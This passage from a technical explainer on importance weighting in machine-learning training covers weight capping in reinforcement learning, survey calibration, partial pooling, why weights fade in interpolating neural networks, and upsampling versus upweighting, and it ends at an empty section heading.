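Developers of language models also cap importance weights in reinforcement learning, where the mismatch is between two versions of the same model. The model generates answers, a scoring system rewards the good ones, and training makes those answers more likely. To save time, many systems generate answers with a slightly older version of the model while the current version is learning. Each answer then gets a weight equal to its probability under the current version divided by its probability under the older one.

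These weights easily become extreme because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or word pieces). If the current model gives each token a probability 1% higher than the older one did, an answer of 1,000 tokens gets a weight of about 21,000.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that capping weights delayed training failure but did not prevent it. Of the methods they tried for capping or discarding extreme weights, a cap of 8 on the weight of a whole answer delayed failure the longest. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using answers up to ten updates old. The effective sample size of the training batches fell first, then the current model diverged sharply from the one generating the answers, and accuracy collapsed.

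Their remedy adjusts the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, according to the effective sample size. It multiplies the rate by the square root of the batch's effective share relative to its normal value, so if that share drops to a quarter of normal, the update is half as large. Unlike a lower cap, a smaller update doesn't change the relative weights, so it limits the damage from a noisy batch without adding bias to that batch's gradient. The full method also subtracts a reference value from the rewards to reduce variance. On a long task in which the model used tools, it took about 42 hours to match the best accuracy of training without any lag, which took 105.

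### Calibrating to known totals

Capping and tempering reduce the variance by giving up part of the correction, while calibration can reduce it by adding information. Jean-Claude Deville and Carl-Erik Särndal set out the general method of calibration in 1992. It finds the weights closest to the design weights that make weighted totals in the sample equal known totals in the population. The Hájek estimator is the simplest case, where the only known total is the number of people.

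Raking is a common way to calibrate weights when the analyst knows the population totals for several traits separately but not for their combinations. Suppose a pollster has 1,000 respondents, of whom 700 live in cities and 500 are under 50. In the population, half the people live in cities and 40% are under 50. The pollster first scales the urban and rural weights to match the population on residence, then scales the weights of the two age groups to match it on age. The second step disturbs the match on residence, so the pollster repeats both steps until both sets of totals fit.

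| Respondents | Number | After matching residence | After matching age | Final total | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, under 50 | 400 | 286 | 253 | 258 | 0.64 |
| Urban, 50 or over | 300 | 214 | 235 | 242 | 0.81 |
| Rural, under 50 | 100 | 167 | 147 | 142 | 1.42 |
| Rural, 50 or over | 200 | 333 | 365 | 358 | 1.79 |

After the first pass, the urban total has fallen from 500 to about 487, and further passes bring it back. The final weights have a design effect of 1.20, so the effective sample size is about 830 by Kish's formula.

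Raking guarantees the correct total for each trait but not for combinations of traits. It keeps the sample's association between residence and age. If the population contained 200 young rural people per thousand, the raked sample would still contain 142. A scarce group defined by a combination of traits therefore needs its own population total.

### Why calibration can lower variance

Let x be the matched variables, and split each outcome into the part that a linear regression on x predicts and a remainder e, so that y = B · x + e. The calibrated total is then

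Σ w · y = B · (known total of x) + Σ w · e.

The first part is the same in every sample, because the calibrated weights reproduce the known total. Only the remainders contribute sampling error. If x explains 80% of the variance in the outcome, calibrating an equal-probability sample removes roughly 80% of the variance of the estimate. This is why the estimate of total expenses from the tax returns was nearly perfect. If x explains nothing, calibration makes the weights less equal without reducing the variance.

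In an example from Chen and colleagues, the choice of x determines the outcome. They sampled 200 of 7,171 Texas schools, with each school's chance of selection proportional to its number of students, and estimated the average number of students per school who receive free lunches. The true average is 325.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Horvitz–Thompson | 321 | 299 to 343 |
| Hájek | 372 | 334 to 409 |
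| Hájek, weights capped at 3 times the mean | 375 | 338 to 412 |
| Calibrated to type of location | 365 | 326 to 404 |
| Linear regression on number of students | 329 | 285 to 374 |
| Flexible curve | 323 | 300 to 347 |

The ratio of the first two estimates implies that the weights in this sample added up to only 86% of the number of schools. Small schools have the largest weights, so the sample probably contained too few of them. The Hájek estimator divides by the smaller total and overestimates the average. Capping takes more weight from small schools and makes the error slightly worse. The regression in the fifth row, also a form of calibration, corrects the shortage of small schools by matching the total number of students, which predicts free lunches well. Calibrating to 12 types of urban and rural location did little to correct the shortage and gave a few schools very large weights.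 The exact ranking means little in a single sample, but the mechanism is general.

Henry notes that calibration can make the weights vary considerably, and that its linear version can produce negative weights. In training, a negative weight would reward the model for getting that example wrong. Deville and Särndal allowed the analyst to limit how much any weight may change, but gave no rule for choosing the limits. Trimming the weights after calibration breaks the match with the known totals, so the analyst has to calibrate again.

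Matching known totals also cannot remove the random differences between sites that Jin and Rothenhäusler describe. If their measure of random shift is 0.01, the shift adds as much variance to a comparison of two sites as sampling only 100 patients would, no matter how many patients there are.

### When estimated weights beat the true ones

Calibration also helps to explain why weights estimated from the data can give a more precise answer than the true importance weights.

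Suppose sampling in the running example is random and the data happen to include 120 scarce examples instead of 100. The true weights are still 50 and 0.505, so the scarce group gets 6,000 of a total of 11,000, or 55% instead of 50%. If the developer instead estimates the weights by dividing the target share by the share observed in the sample, the scarce group gets exactly half. With the true weights, the group's share typically misses 50% by 2.5 points. When the group means are two standard deviations apart, the error from this miss is as large as the error from noise within the groups. Using the estimated weights removes the error from the miss.

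*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows when this also holds for weights that depend on continuous inputs. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to set the width of a prediction interval so that it contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, here 80%. Under covariate shift, each held-out example gets an importance weight. In one simulation, the inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 in training and on 1 in the target, and the analyst estimates the distance between the centres. The next table shows the variance of the interval's actual coverage, multiplied by 2,000, the number of held-out examples.

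| Weights | Training inputs used to estimate them | Target inputs | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | – | – | 0.734 |
| Estimated | The held-out examples themselves | 8,000 | 0.714 |
| Estimated | The held-out examples themselves | 2,000 | 0.732 |
| Estimated | The held-out examples themselves | 500 | 0.812 |
| Estimated | A separate sample of 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.785 |

Estimation helps only if the analyst uses the same examples that the weights will apply to, because the weights then correct for chance variation in that sample. A separate sample adds chance variation of its own. The target sample must also be large enough, which means larger than the held-out set in this simulation and about 1.8 times its size in a second one.

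The gains are modest, at 3% here and about 10% at best in the second simulation, and they depend on the analyst having the right form for the weights. Even a developer who knows the design probabilities exactly should still consider rescaling the weights to fit the observed sample. The standard error must then account for the fact that the weights were estimated. Pournaderi shows that a bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the data, gives the right variance only if it recomputes the weights for each resample.

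### Partial pooling

All the methods so far change the weights. Partial pooling changes the group's estimate, pulling it towards the overall mean by an amount that depends on how little data the group has. In the simplest version that Chen and colleagues describe, the estimate for a group with n examples is

f · (group's own mean) + (1 − f) · (overall mean), where f = n / (n + σ²/τ²).

Here σ² is the variance within groups, and τ² is the variance of the true group means around their common average. The ratio σ²/τ² is the number of examples at which the group's own data and the overall mean get equal weight. Each group's estimate moves toward the overall mean as τ shrinks to zero, which gives the unweighted analysis, and toward the group's own mean as τ grows, which gives the fully weighted one.

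Pooling the groups and then averaging them over the target gives each scarce example an implied weight, which the table shows for the running example.

| Spread of the group means, τ | f for the scarce group | Scarce group's share of the target estimate | Equivalent cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05σ | 0.20 | 10% | 10 |
| 0.1σ | 0.50 | 25% | 25 |
| 0.5σ | 0.96 | 48% | 48 |

A cap of 10 therefore amounts to assuming that group means typically lie within about a twentieth of a standard deviation of their average. Few developers would knowingly assume this, at least about a group they had singled out because the model might perform poorly on it.

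With dozens of groups, the analyst can estimate τ from how much the group means vary beyond what chance would produce. The amount of shrinkage then depends on the data, unlike a fixed cap. With two groups, there is only one gap from which to estimate τ, so the analyst has to set it using outside knowledge.

A poor choice of τ distorts estimates most for unusual groups. Suppose the scarce group's true mean lies 0.3σ from the overall mean and the analyst sets τ to 0.1σ. The pooled estimate then has a typical error of 0.16σ, compared with 0.10σ for the group's own mean. Similarly, with f at one half, pooling with the model's overall error rate of 5.3% would make a group's 35% error rate appear to be about 20%.

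Michael Elliott and Roderick Little studied ways to reduce this risk in 2000. Chen and colleagues report that simple versions of pooling gained the most precision when group means were only weakly related to the selection probabilities, but smoothed too much when the relation was strong. Shrinking the group means towards a smooth curve fitted across the selection probabilities, instead of towards a single overall mean, was much safer because it preserved the correction when the weights were needed to remove bias and still gave a moderate gain in precision when they were not.

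## Why weights can stop working in large neural networks

Capping, tempering and calibration work only if the weights influence the trained model. In a large neural network they may not, because the network can fit every training example exactly, which is called interpolation. Once an example's loss is close to zero, multiplying it by 50 leaves it close to zero. A model that fits every example is therefore nearly optimal under any weights, so the weights no longer determine which model results from training.

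A small model usually has to make some errors, and the weights determine where it makes them, as in the earlier example of fitting a straight line to curved data.

### Which solution training reaches

A large network can fit its training data exactly in many ways, and the path of training determines which fit it reaches. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and predicts a + b for its only training example, whose outcome is 2. The settings (0, 2), (1, 1) and (5, −3) all fit. Under squared loss, each step of gradient descent changes a and b by the same amount, so training that starts from zero ends at (1, 1). Giving the example a larger weight makes the steps longer but does not change their direction.

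In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version for linear models with more parameters than examples. Each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters. If no input is a linear combination of the others, only one set of parameters reachable in this way fits all the examples. The result also covers weights that change during training, if they settle at positive values. They checked this by training a model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed class weights and a method that keeps adjusting the weights all ended at the same parameters.

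### Logistic loss and the maximum-margin boundary

Most classifiers minimise a logistic loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it. The classifier gives each example a score and predicts the scarce class if the score is positive. An example's margin m is its score if it is from the scarce class and minus its score if it is from the common class, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is approximately e^(−m) when m is large.

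Training data are separable if some parameter setting gives every example a positive margin. In a linear classifier, doubling those parameters doubles every margin and lowers every loss, so gradient descent makes the parameters grow without limit. The boundary between the two predictions depends only on the ratios between the parameters.

Suppose that in the running example all 9,900 common cases lie at x = −1 and all 100 scarce cases at x = 1, and that the score is s·x + b. With e^(−m) as the loss and very small steps from s = b = 0, each group's margin is

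log(1 + 2Wt),

where W is the group's share of the total weight and t is the training time (the number of steps times the learning rate). Because W is inside the logarithm, changing it eventually just adds a constant to a margin that keeps growing. The next table shows where the boundary lies for three sets of weights.

| Training time | No weights (scarce share 1%) | Full weights (50%) | Scarce share 99% |
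|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0 | −0.89 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0 | −0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.19 | 0 | −0.19 |

All three boundaries approach 0, halfway between the groups. This is the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*. A weight of 50 has the same effect on the loss as 50 copies of an example, and copies in the same place don't change the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.

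The midpoint suits the target in this example, but in real data the maximum-margin boundary often favours the common group. A sample of 9,900 usually contains more extreme cases than a sample of 100, so the common group's outliers push the boundary towards the scarce group's centre.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* proves that, for a linear model on separable data, the distance from the maximum-margin solution is at most a constant divided by log t, where t is the training time. The weights affect the constant but not the solution that training approaches. Halving the bound requires squaring the training time, so the weights can matter for a long time before their effect fades. They continue to matter on data that the model can't separate. For example, if two identical inputs have different labels, no parameter setting fits both, and the weights determine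 the predicted probability.

### The first experiments

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the effect of weights also fades in realistic networks. They trained an image network on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs from CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They used 17 sets of class weights, ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and repeated each run with nine random starting points.

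Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but by the end there was no clear relation between the two. Without regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting the training data too closely, every set of weights gave a test accuracy between 80% and 85%.

The differently weighted networks also tended to agree on individual images. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine runs for each of 17 sets of weights, and on average 82% of the votes agreed on an image's label. Among single runs with the same weights, an average of 78% agreed. The comparison overstates the agreement across different weights, because a majority vote removes some of the randomness of single runs. But if weights of 256 to 1 had kept their early effect, the votes would have differed far more.

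The effect of weights took much longer to fade than many training runs last. Developers usually adapt the language model BERT to a new task in three or four epochs, or passes through the data. When Byrd and Lipton trained it to recognise paraphrases, its predictions under the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. A model trained for only a few epochs may therefore still respond strongly to weights.

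A penalty on large parameters preserved some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Weights also had some effect in a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. This effect disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed the normalisation, but they could not fully explain why.

The main experiment used balanced classes, so the weights had no imbalance to correct. In a further test, Byrd and Lipton removed some images of one class and reduced the weight of the other class to compensate. The trained networks still favoured the class with more images.

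### Why larger models can do worse

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that accuracy on scarce groups could fall as a model grew, even when all groups had equal total weight. To vary model size, they changed the width of a network that recognises blond hair on CelebA, and on Waterbirds they fitted a logistic regression to between 1 and 10,000 random features computed from a fixed image network. If larger models merely ignored the weights, one might expect accuracy on scarce groups to stop improving rather than fall.

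| Data set | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Networks that fit every example | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Models that fit every example | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen a model that did badly on the scarce groups.

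One explanation is based on how many examples a model has to memorise, that is, fit using accidental details that don't help with new cases. A model can classify most Waterbirds photographs by the background and memorise the rest, where the bird appears against an unusual background. Or it can use the bird itself and memorise the photographs in which the bird is hard to recognise. Training tends towards the solution with the smallest parameters, which is usually the one that requires less memorising.

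Sagawa and colleagues tested this with 3,000 artificial examples. Each contained 100 noisy measurements of the label and 100 much cleaner measurements of an attribute that matched the label 90% of the time. Averaging the label measurements still gives the wrong answer for about 16% of examples, so a model that relies on them has to memorise roughly 480. A model that relies on the attribute has to memorise only the 300 examples where the attribute and label differ. The largest models relied on the attribute, and their worst-group error was about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model.

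When the groups were equally common, the attribute was wrong for 1,500 examples, and larger models had lower worst-group error than smaller ones. Weights can't produce this change, because a model still has to memorise a weighted example only once. In a simplified linear model, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the worst-group error can be at least two thirds for a large model, with or without weights, while a small weighted model stays below one quarter. The proof requires that the attribute have very little noise and that the scarce groups make up at most one in 2,001 examples.

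*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on the attribute can improve predictions for new cases from the same mix as the training data.

### How far the theory applies

Zhai and colleagues extended their result from linear models to very wide networks with squared loss. As width grows, the difference between the predictions of the weighted and unweighted networks at the end of training shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power −1/4. The proof relies on very wide networks behaving almost like linear models whose features stay fixed during training.

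Practical networks change their features, and developers rarely train them indefinitely. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. Their result for logistic loss without regularisation covers only linear models, because a linear model no longer approximates the network well as the parameters grow. The theory therefore explains why the effect of weights fades, but it doesn't prove that the effect disappears in every large network.

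### The order in which a network learns

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) examined what weights do before their effect fades. They trained a small image network on four classes of handwritten digit, two common (100 images each) and two scarce (10 each). Without weights, the network learned to tell the two common classes apart by step 40, to separate common from scarce by step 150, and to tell the two scarce classes apart only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it learned all three distinctions more evenly, by about step 70.

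Accuracy on new images of the scarce classes also rose earlier with weights. The timing depended on the digits, since 0 and 1 are easier to tell apart than 2 and 3, but weights sped up learning of the scarce classes in every combination tested.

To explain the order, Zhao and Thrampoulidis analysed a simplified network with squared loss. Each training example has its own adjustable set of features, and a final layer turns them into class scores. They split the matrix of correct labels into the three distinctions and calculated the strength of each, called its singular value, which grows with the number of examples involved. When training starts from very small values, the network learns each distinction in a sudden step, at a time inversely proportional to its singular value.

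Weights multiply these strengths. The proof uses inverse-square-root weights. R is the size of a common class divided by the size of a scarce one, and the table shows the learning times for R = 10 in the model's units.

| Distinction | Time without weights | Time with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Between the common classes | 1/√R = 0.32 | 1/√(R + 1) = 0.30 |
| Between common and scarce | √(2/(R + 1)) = 0.43 | √2/(√R + 1) = 0.34 |
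| Between the scarce classes | 1 | 1/√(R + 1) = 0.30 |

Without weights, the last distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the first, or about ten times as long at the running example's 99-to-1 imbalance. With weights, it takes at most 41% longer, however large the imbalance. By the same calculation, full inverse-frequency weights would overcorrect, and the network would learn to tell the scarce classes apart √R times faster than the common ones.

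With or without weights, every distinction eventually reaches the full strength it has in the labels, and the network fits every training example. The proof covers only the training data, because features that belong to one training example give no information about a new case. The network's results on new images are therefore the only evidence here that the head start also helps beyond the training data.

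### What happens to the variance

As weights lose their effect, the variance they add also changes. The design effect of 25 in the running example comes from giving 100 noisy examples half the total weight. In a network that interpolates, a scarce example's weight no longer determines how closely the network fits it. If five scarce examples have wrong labels, the network fits all five whether their weight is 50, 10 or 1.

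Where the theorem of Zhai and colleagues holds, the weighted and unweighted networks end up the same, with the same bias and variance. Full weights then neither reduce precision nor correct anything, and capping them makes no difference. The noise in the scarce examples still affects the model. Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of their training images the wrong label, and weights still had little effect on the final predictions because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

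A remedy that restores the weights' influence therefore also restores the variance they add. The developer again has to decide how large the weights should be, this time together with which remedy to use.

### Stopping early and regularising strongly

Early stopping ends training before the network fits every example, while the weights still influence what it learns. Developers usually choose the stopping point by accuracy on held-out data, either weighted to match the target distribution or measured on the group with the lowest accuracy.

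A strong penalty on large parameters prevents an exact fit even after long training. Suppose the developer adds a penalty of (μ/2)·(a² + b²) to the model that predicts a + b for an outcome of 2, and uses half the squared error as the loss. With weight w, the prediction becomes 2 · 2w/(2w + μ).

| Penalty μ | Prediction with weight 0.505 | Prediction with weight 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
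| 10 | 0.18 | 1.82 |

With the weak penalty, the model fits the example almost exactly at either weight, but with the strong penalty it fits well only if the weight is large. Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for wide networks with squared loss. If the regularised network's training loss falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most about a constant times √ε. A penalty that leaves the training loss near zero therefore does little to restore the effect of the weights.

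Byrd and Lipton objected that the effect of a weight depends on the regularization penalty or stopping time, which has nothing to do with the target distribution. A weight of 50 can have a different effect after ten epochs than after a hundred. The developer should therefore tune the weights jointly with the penalty or stopping time.

### Raising the weight of the worst group

The shifting weights that Sagawa and colleagues tested in 2019 come from a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which aims to minimise the highest group loss. During training, it updates each group's weight by the rule

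new weight ∝ old weight · exp(ν · group loss),

where ν sets the speed, and rescales the weights to add up to one. The model then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. If two groups have equal weights and losses of 2 and 0.2, one update with ν = 0.1 changes the weights to about 54% and 46%. The weight of the group with the higher loss keeps growing until the other group's loss catches up.

The rule uses training losses, so it has no high-loss group to upweight once the network fits every group. The table shows worst-group test accuracy for ordinary training and group DRO.

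| Data set | Regularisation | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

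With standard regularisation, the networks fitted nearly all the training data, and group DRO gained almost nothing on CelebA and MultiNLI. But it gained 17 points on Waterbirds, even though the network fitted the training data perfectly. The theory for very wide networks would not predict this gain.

Regularisation alone made ordinary training worse on both image data sets. When the network can't fit all the training examples, ordinary training loses accuracy on the scarce groups, because they contribute little to the average loss. Group DRO prevents this, and regularisation keeps the test accuracy close to the training accuracy. The regularisation penalty had to be 1,000 times its usual value for CelebA and 10,000 times for Waterbirds. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty did not.

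Even then, the smallest Waterbirds group had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's training loss before comparing the groups, where n is the group's size and C is a constant that the developer tunes. In the running example, C = 1 adds 0.1 for the scarce group and 0.01 for the common one, so training has to fit the scarce group more closely to allow for its larger gap. With the strong penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, the worst group gained only 1.1 points.

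### Changing the loss

Weights lose their effect under logistic loss because its tail is exponential. When an example with weight w has a large margin m, its loss is about w · e^(−m), which equals e^(−(m − log w)). A weight of 99 therefore shifts the margin by only log 99, or about 4.6, which becomes negligible as margins grow. Wang and colleagues replace the exponential tail with a polynomial one, such as 1/m, so that a weight scales the margin by a constant factor and its effect persists.

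In the one-dimensional example, each group's margin under the 1/m tail eventually grows with the cube root of W · t. The boundary settles at 0 with full weights, but at 0.64, much closer to the scarce group, without them. Weights therefore matter more under this loss, and longer training does not undo the harm of leaving them out.

When examples have many features, the model can fit each one almost separately, and full weights may be too small. Wang and colleagues show that an example's influence on the boundary then grows only with the cube root of its weight. A scarce example would need 99³, or about 970,000, times the weight of a common one to have as much influence as 99 common ones. They prove that cubed weights can bring the error on a balanced target close to zero in a setting where the maximum-margin classifier is wrong at least one time in eight. The proof assumes well-separated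 groups and far more features than examples, so it does not show that such extreme weights are safe in general.

They also tested the loss on networks that fit all their training data. One dataset had cats and dogs at a ratio of 10 to 1, and the other was a 2% sample of CelebA with 33 examples in its smallest group. With weights, the polynomial loss beat the usual loss by up to 9 percentage points in test accuracy. Raising the weights to a power improved accuracy further, but training remained stable only up to a power of 1.5 for cats and dogs and 2 for CelebA. Early stopping helped both losses, and on CelebA the polynomial loss with early stopping and squared weights had the highest average accuracy.

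Another approach changes the margins directly. Logit adjustment adds a constant to each class's score during training, typically based on the logarithm of the class frequency. The effect of this constant, like that of a weight, fades as the margins grow. Dividing each class's score by a different constant has a lasting effect. If training requires the scarce class's margin to be three times the common class's, the boundary in the one-dimensional example settles at −0.5, three times as far from the scarce cases as from the common ones.

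Wang and colleagues note that there is little guidance on choosing these constants. On the cats and dogs, a loss that combines both kinds of adjustment reached 58.6% accuracy with settings from the published range. A wider search of settings raised that by 10 points, 2 points above the polynomial loss. Because tuning affects accuracy this much, small differences between these losses are weak evidence that one is better.

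### Retraining only the last layer

A developer can also keep the trained network's features and refit only its last layer, as in the tests by Holstege and colleagues. This reduces the number of parameters to fit from millions to a few hundred or a few thousand. If the refitted layer can't separate all the examples, weights affect the solution again. Stromberg and colleagues derived their weight ratio for this case.

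The retraining examples should be new to the network, because it may have memorised its original training examples, which would make them look easier to separate than new cases. With very few new examples, even the last layer may fit all of them, and the weights would again lose their effect. Retraining also can't recover information that the features don't contain, so if the network has learned only to recognise backgrounds, retraining its last layer won't make it recognise birds, however the examples are weighted.

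### Estimating weights during training

Some recent methods recalculate the weights as the network learns. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small validation set from the target distribution. For each batch of training examples, the method compares the network's losses or internal features on the batch with those on validation examples. It then adjusts the weights so that the weighted batch resembles the validation data, and uses these weights to update the network.

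An earlier version solved a full optimisation problem for every batch. The new version usually takes a single gradient step from the previous weights, because the network's features will change before an exact solution becomes useful. Fang and colleagues report similar or better accuracy with much less training time, including on a large image collection in which 40% of the labels were wrong.

Bad labels suit such methods because a weight close to zero can keep the network from fitting a wrong label early in training. The theorems on fading weights assume that every weight stays above zero, and an example with zero weight has no influence on the boundary. Scarce groups instead need larger weights on correctly labelled examples, and the effect of those weights can still fade if the network goes on to fit every training example. A small validation set may also contain only a few scarce cases,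 and their noise then affects the estimated weights as well as the model.

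## Weighting the loss, resampling, discarding or adding examples

A developer can give a scarce group more influence by multiplying the loss on its examples, drawing those examples more often during training (upsampling), discarding examples of the common group (downsampling), or obtaining more examples of the scarce group. Each method can make the two groups count equally, but the methods differ in how noisy the training steps are, how often the model sees the same examples and how much information it gets.

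A network usually updates its parameters after each small random batch of examples rather than after a full pass through the data. The table shows what batches of 100 contain in the running example. The last column gives Kish's effective sample size for an average that counts both groups equally.

| Method | Scarce examples per batch, on average | Batches with none | Uses of each scarce example per 10,000 draws | Effective sample size |
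|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight the loss | 1 | 37% | 1 | 396 |
| Draw both groups equally often | 50 | almost none | 50 | 396 |
| Discard 9,800 common examples | 50 | almost none | 50 | 200 |
| Add 100 scarce examples and weight the loss | 2 | 14% | 1 | 784 |
| Add 9,800 scarce examples | 50 | almost none | 0.5 | 19,800 |

With a weighted loss, the scarce group contributes nothing to more than a third of the training steps. In about a quarter of all steps, the batch has two or more scarce examples, so the group contributes at least twice its intended amount.

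### Why upsampling and upweighting differ

Practitioners often treat upsampling and upweighting as interchangeable. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, worked out when that is correct. Let f be a group's share of the data, p the share the developer wants it to have, and L its average loss. Upsampling draws the group with probability p, so the expected loss is Σ p · L. Upweighting draws the group with probability f and multiplies its loss by p/f, which gives

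Σ f · (p/f) · L = Σ p · L.

Full gradient descent computes this whole sum at every step, so both methods take identical steps. With batches, the two gradients agree only on average. Their variances can differ, and since the averages are equal, it is enough to compare the mean squared gradients. The proof by Li and colleagues treats every example's gradient as having the same size, G. The mean square is then G² for upsampling and

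G² · Σ p²/f

for upweighting. The sum is never below 1. It is also the design effect from Kish's formula, about 25 in the running example. Late in training, when the average gradient is near zero, a weighted batch would therefore need about 2,500 examples to be as precise as an upsampled batch of 100.

The running example assumes equal gradients. If the scarce examples' gradients are instead less than about a tenth the size of the common examples', upweighting has the lower variance. This could happen once a network has memorised its scarce examples.

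Li and colleagues upsample by drawing each group with probability proportional to its size raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is a temperature. A temperature of 1 keeps the original mix, and a very high one draws all groups equally often. When two groups are equally frequent in the target, this sampling gives them the same relative influence as weights tempered with an exponent of 1 − 1/τ. Using weights instead adds variance, and the increase grows with the temperature. In the running example, the mean squared gradient is 1.7 times as large with weights as with upsampling at τ = 2, and 8.6 times as large at τ = 5.

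### Translation experiments and Cooldown

To test this, Li and colleagues trained a model to translate English into Czech and Romanian. They had 56 million sentence pairs for Czech and 600,000 for Romanian, so Romanian made up about 1% of the data, the same share as the scarce group in the running example. The variance of the gradient's length between batches was 2.25 with weighting and 0.62 with upsampling.

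The model also learned faster with upsampling at each temperature tested (2, 3 and 5), and the advantage grew with the temperature. Given enough training steps, both methods reached the same validation loss. But when Romanian was paired with French, upsampling at a temperature of 3 or 5 made the model overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French.

Their remedy, Cooldown, uses a temperature of 5 for the first half of training and 1 for the second. They tested it on translation from English into several languages. The table shows results for four of those languages as BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches human ones.

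| Language | Sentence pairs | τ = 1 | τ = 5 | Cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1 million | 38.9 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Hausa | 102,000 | 41.9 | 46.3 | 47.4 |
| Kazakh | 83,000 | 22.4 | 26.8 | 26.0 |
| Uyghur | 76,000 | 10.8 | 9.4 | 11.0 |

Cooldown kept most of the gain for Hausa and Kazakh while nearly restoring the Spanish score. Constant upsampling gave worse results on Uyghur, the language with the least data, than no upsampling. In a separate comparison, upsampling early in training worked better than upsampling late. Lowering the temperature in many small steps did worse than a single drop, although Li and colleagues did not search the possible schedules exhaustively.

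### Large weights and the learning rate

An, Ying and Zhu (2020) showed in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* that large weights can also make training unstable. Their model has one parameter, θ, and its loss has two valleys. The first group creates the valley at −1, and the second creates a deeper one at 1. The second group makes up 60% of the population but only 10% of the data, so its examples get a weight of 6.

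Suppose training is close to the better valley and draws an example from the second group. With learning rate η and weight w, the step multiplies the distance from the valley's lowest point by 1 − ηw. If ηw exceeds 2, the step ends further from that point than it started. The weight here is 6, so training is stable only if η is at most 2/w, or one third. In the worse valley the weight is 0.44, so the limit is 4.5. At a learning rate of 0.5, a weighted run that started near the better valley ended in the worse one. Upsampling gives every example a weight of 1, so its limit is 2 in both valleys. With the running example's weight of 50, the limit in a valley like the better one would be 0.04.

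A low learning rate does not fully solve the problem. In a second example with V-shaped valleys, a weighted run at a learning rate of 0.12 still left the better valley. Examples from the scarce group are sampled rarely but cause large updates, so the steps are noisiest in the valley that group creates, and training leaves it more easily.

An and colleagues also compared the methods on real data. In one test, models predicted which of a bank's customers would open a term deposit, using data on 4,640 who did and 36,548 who did not. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It was 0.928 for ordinary training, 0.931 with weights and 0.952 with upsampling. Every method used the optimiser's default settings and trained for only five epochs, so a lower learning rate or longer training might have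 narrowed the gap. In a second test, on house prices, the mean squared error with upsampling was 12% lower than with the best weighted version.

### Noise that computation can remove

These experiments concern optimisation noise, which comes from the random choice of batches. Developers can reduce it by using larger batches, lowering the learning rate or averaging over more steps. Sampling noise comes from which 100 scarce cases happened to enter the data set, and more computation cannot reduce it.

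Suppose the true average gradient at some parameter setting is zero, and the gradients of single examples have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The table shows the typical error in the estimated average gradient when the developer draws examples at random, with replacement, from the running example's data.

| Draws | Weighted loss | Upsampling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.071 | 0.051 |
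| 1,000,000 | 0.051 | 0.050 |

Both columns approach 0.050, which is 1/√396. Upsampling gets there much sooner but cannot go lower, because using an example 50 times gives no more information than using it once. This agrees with the translation experiments, where the two methods reached the same loss.

In a network that interpolates its training data, the effect of upsampling fades, just as the effect of weighting does, because copying examples doesn't move the maximum-margin boundary. Discarding common examples can move the boundary, because some of the discarded examples may have determined its position.

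### What discarding loses

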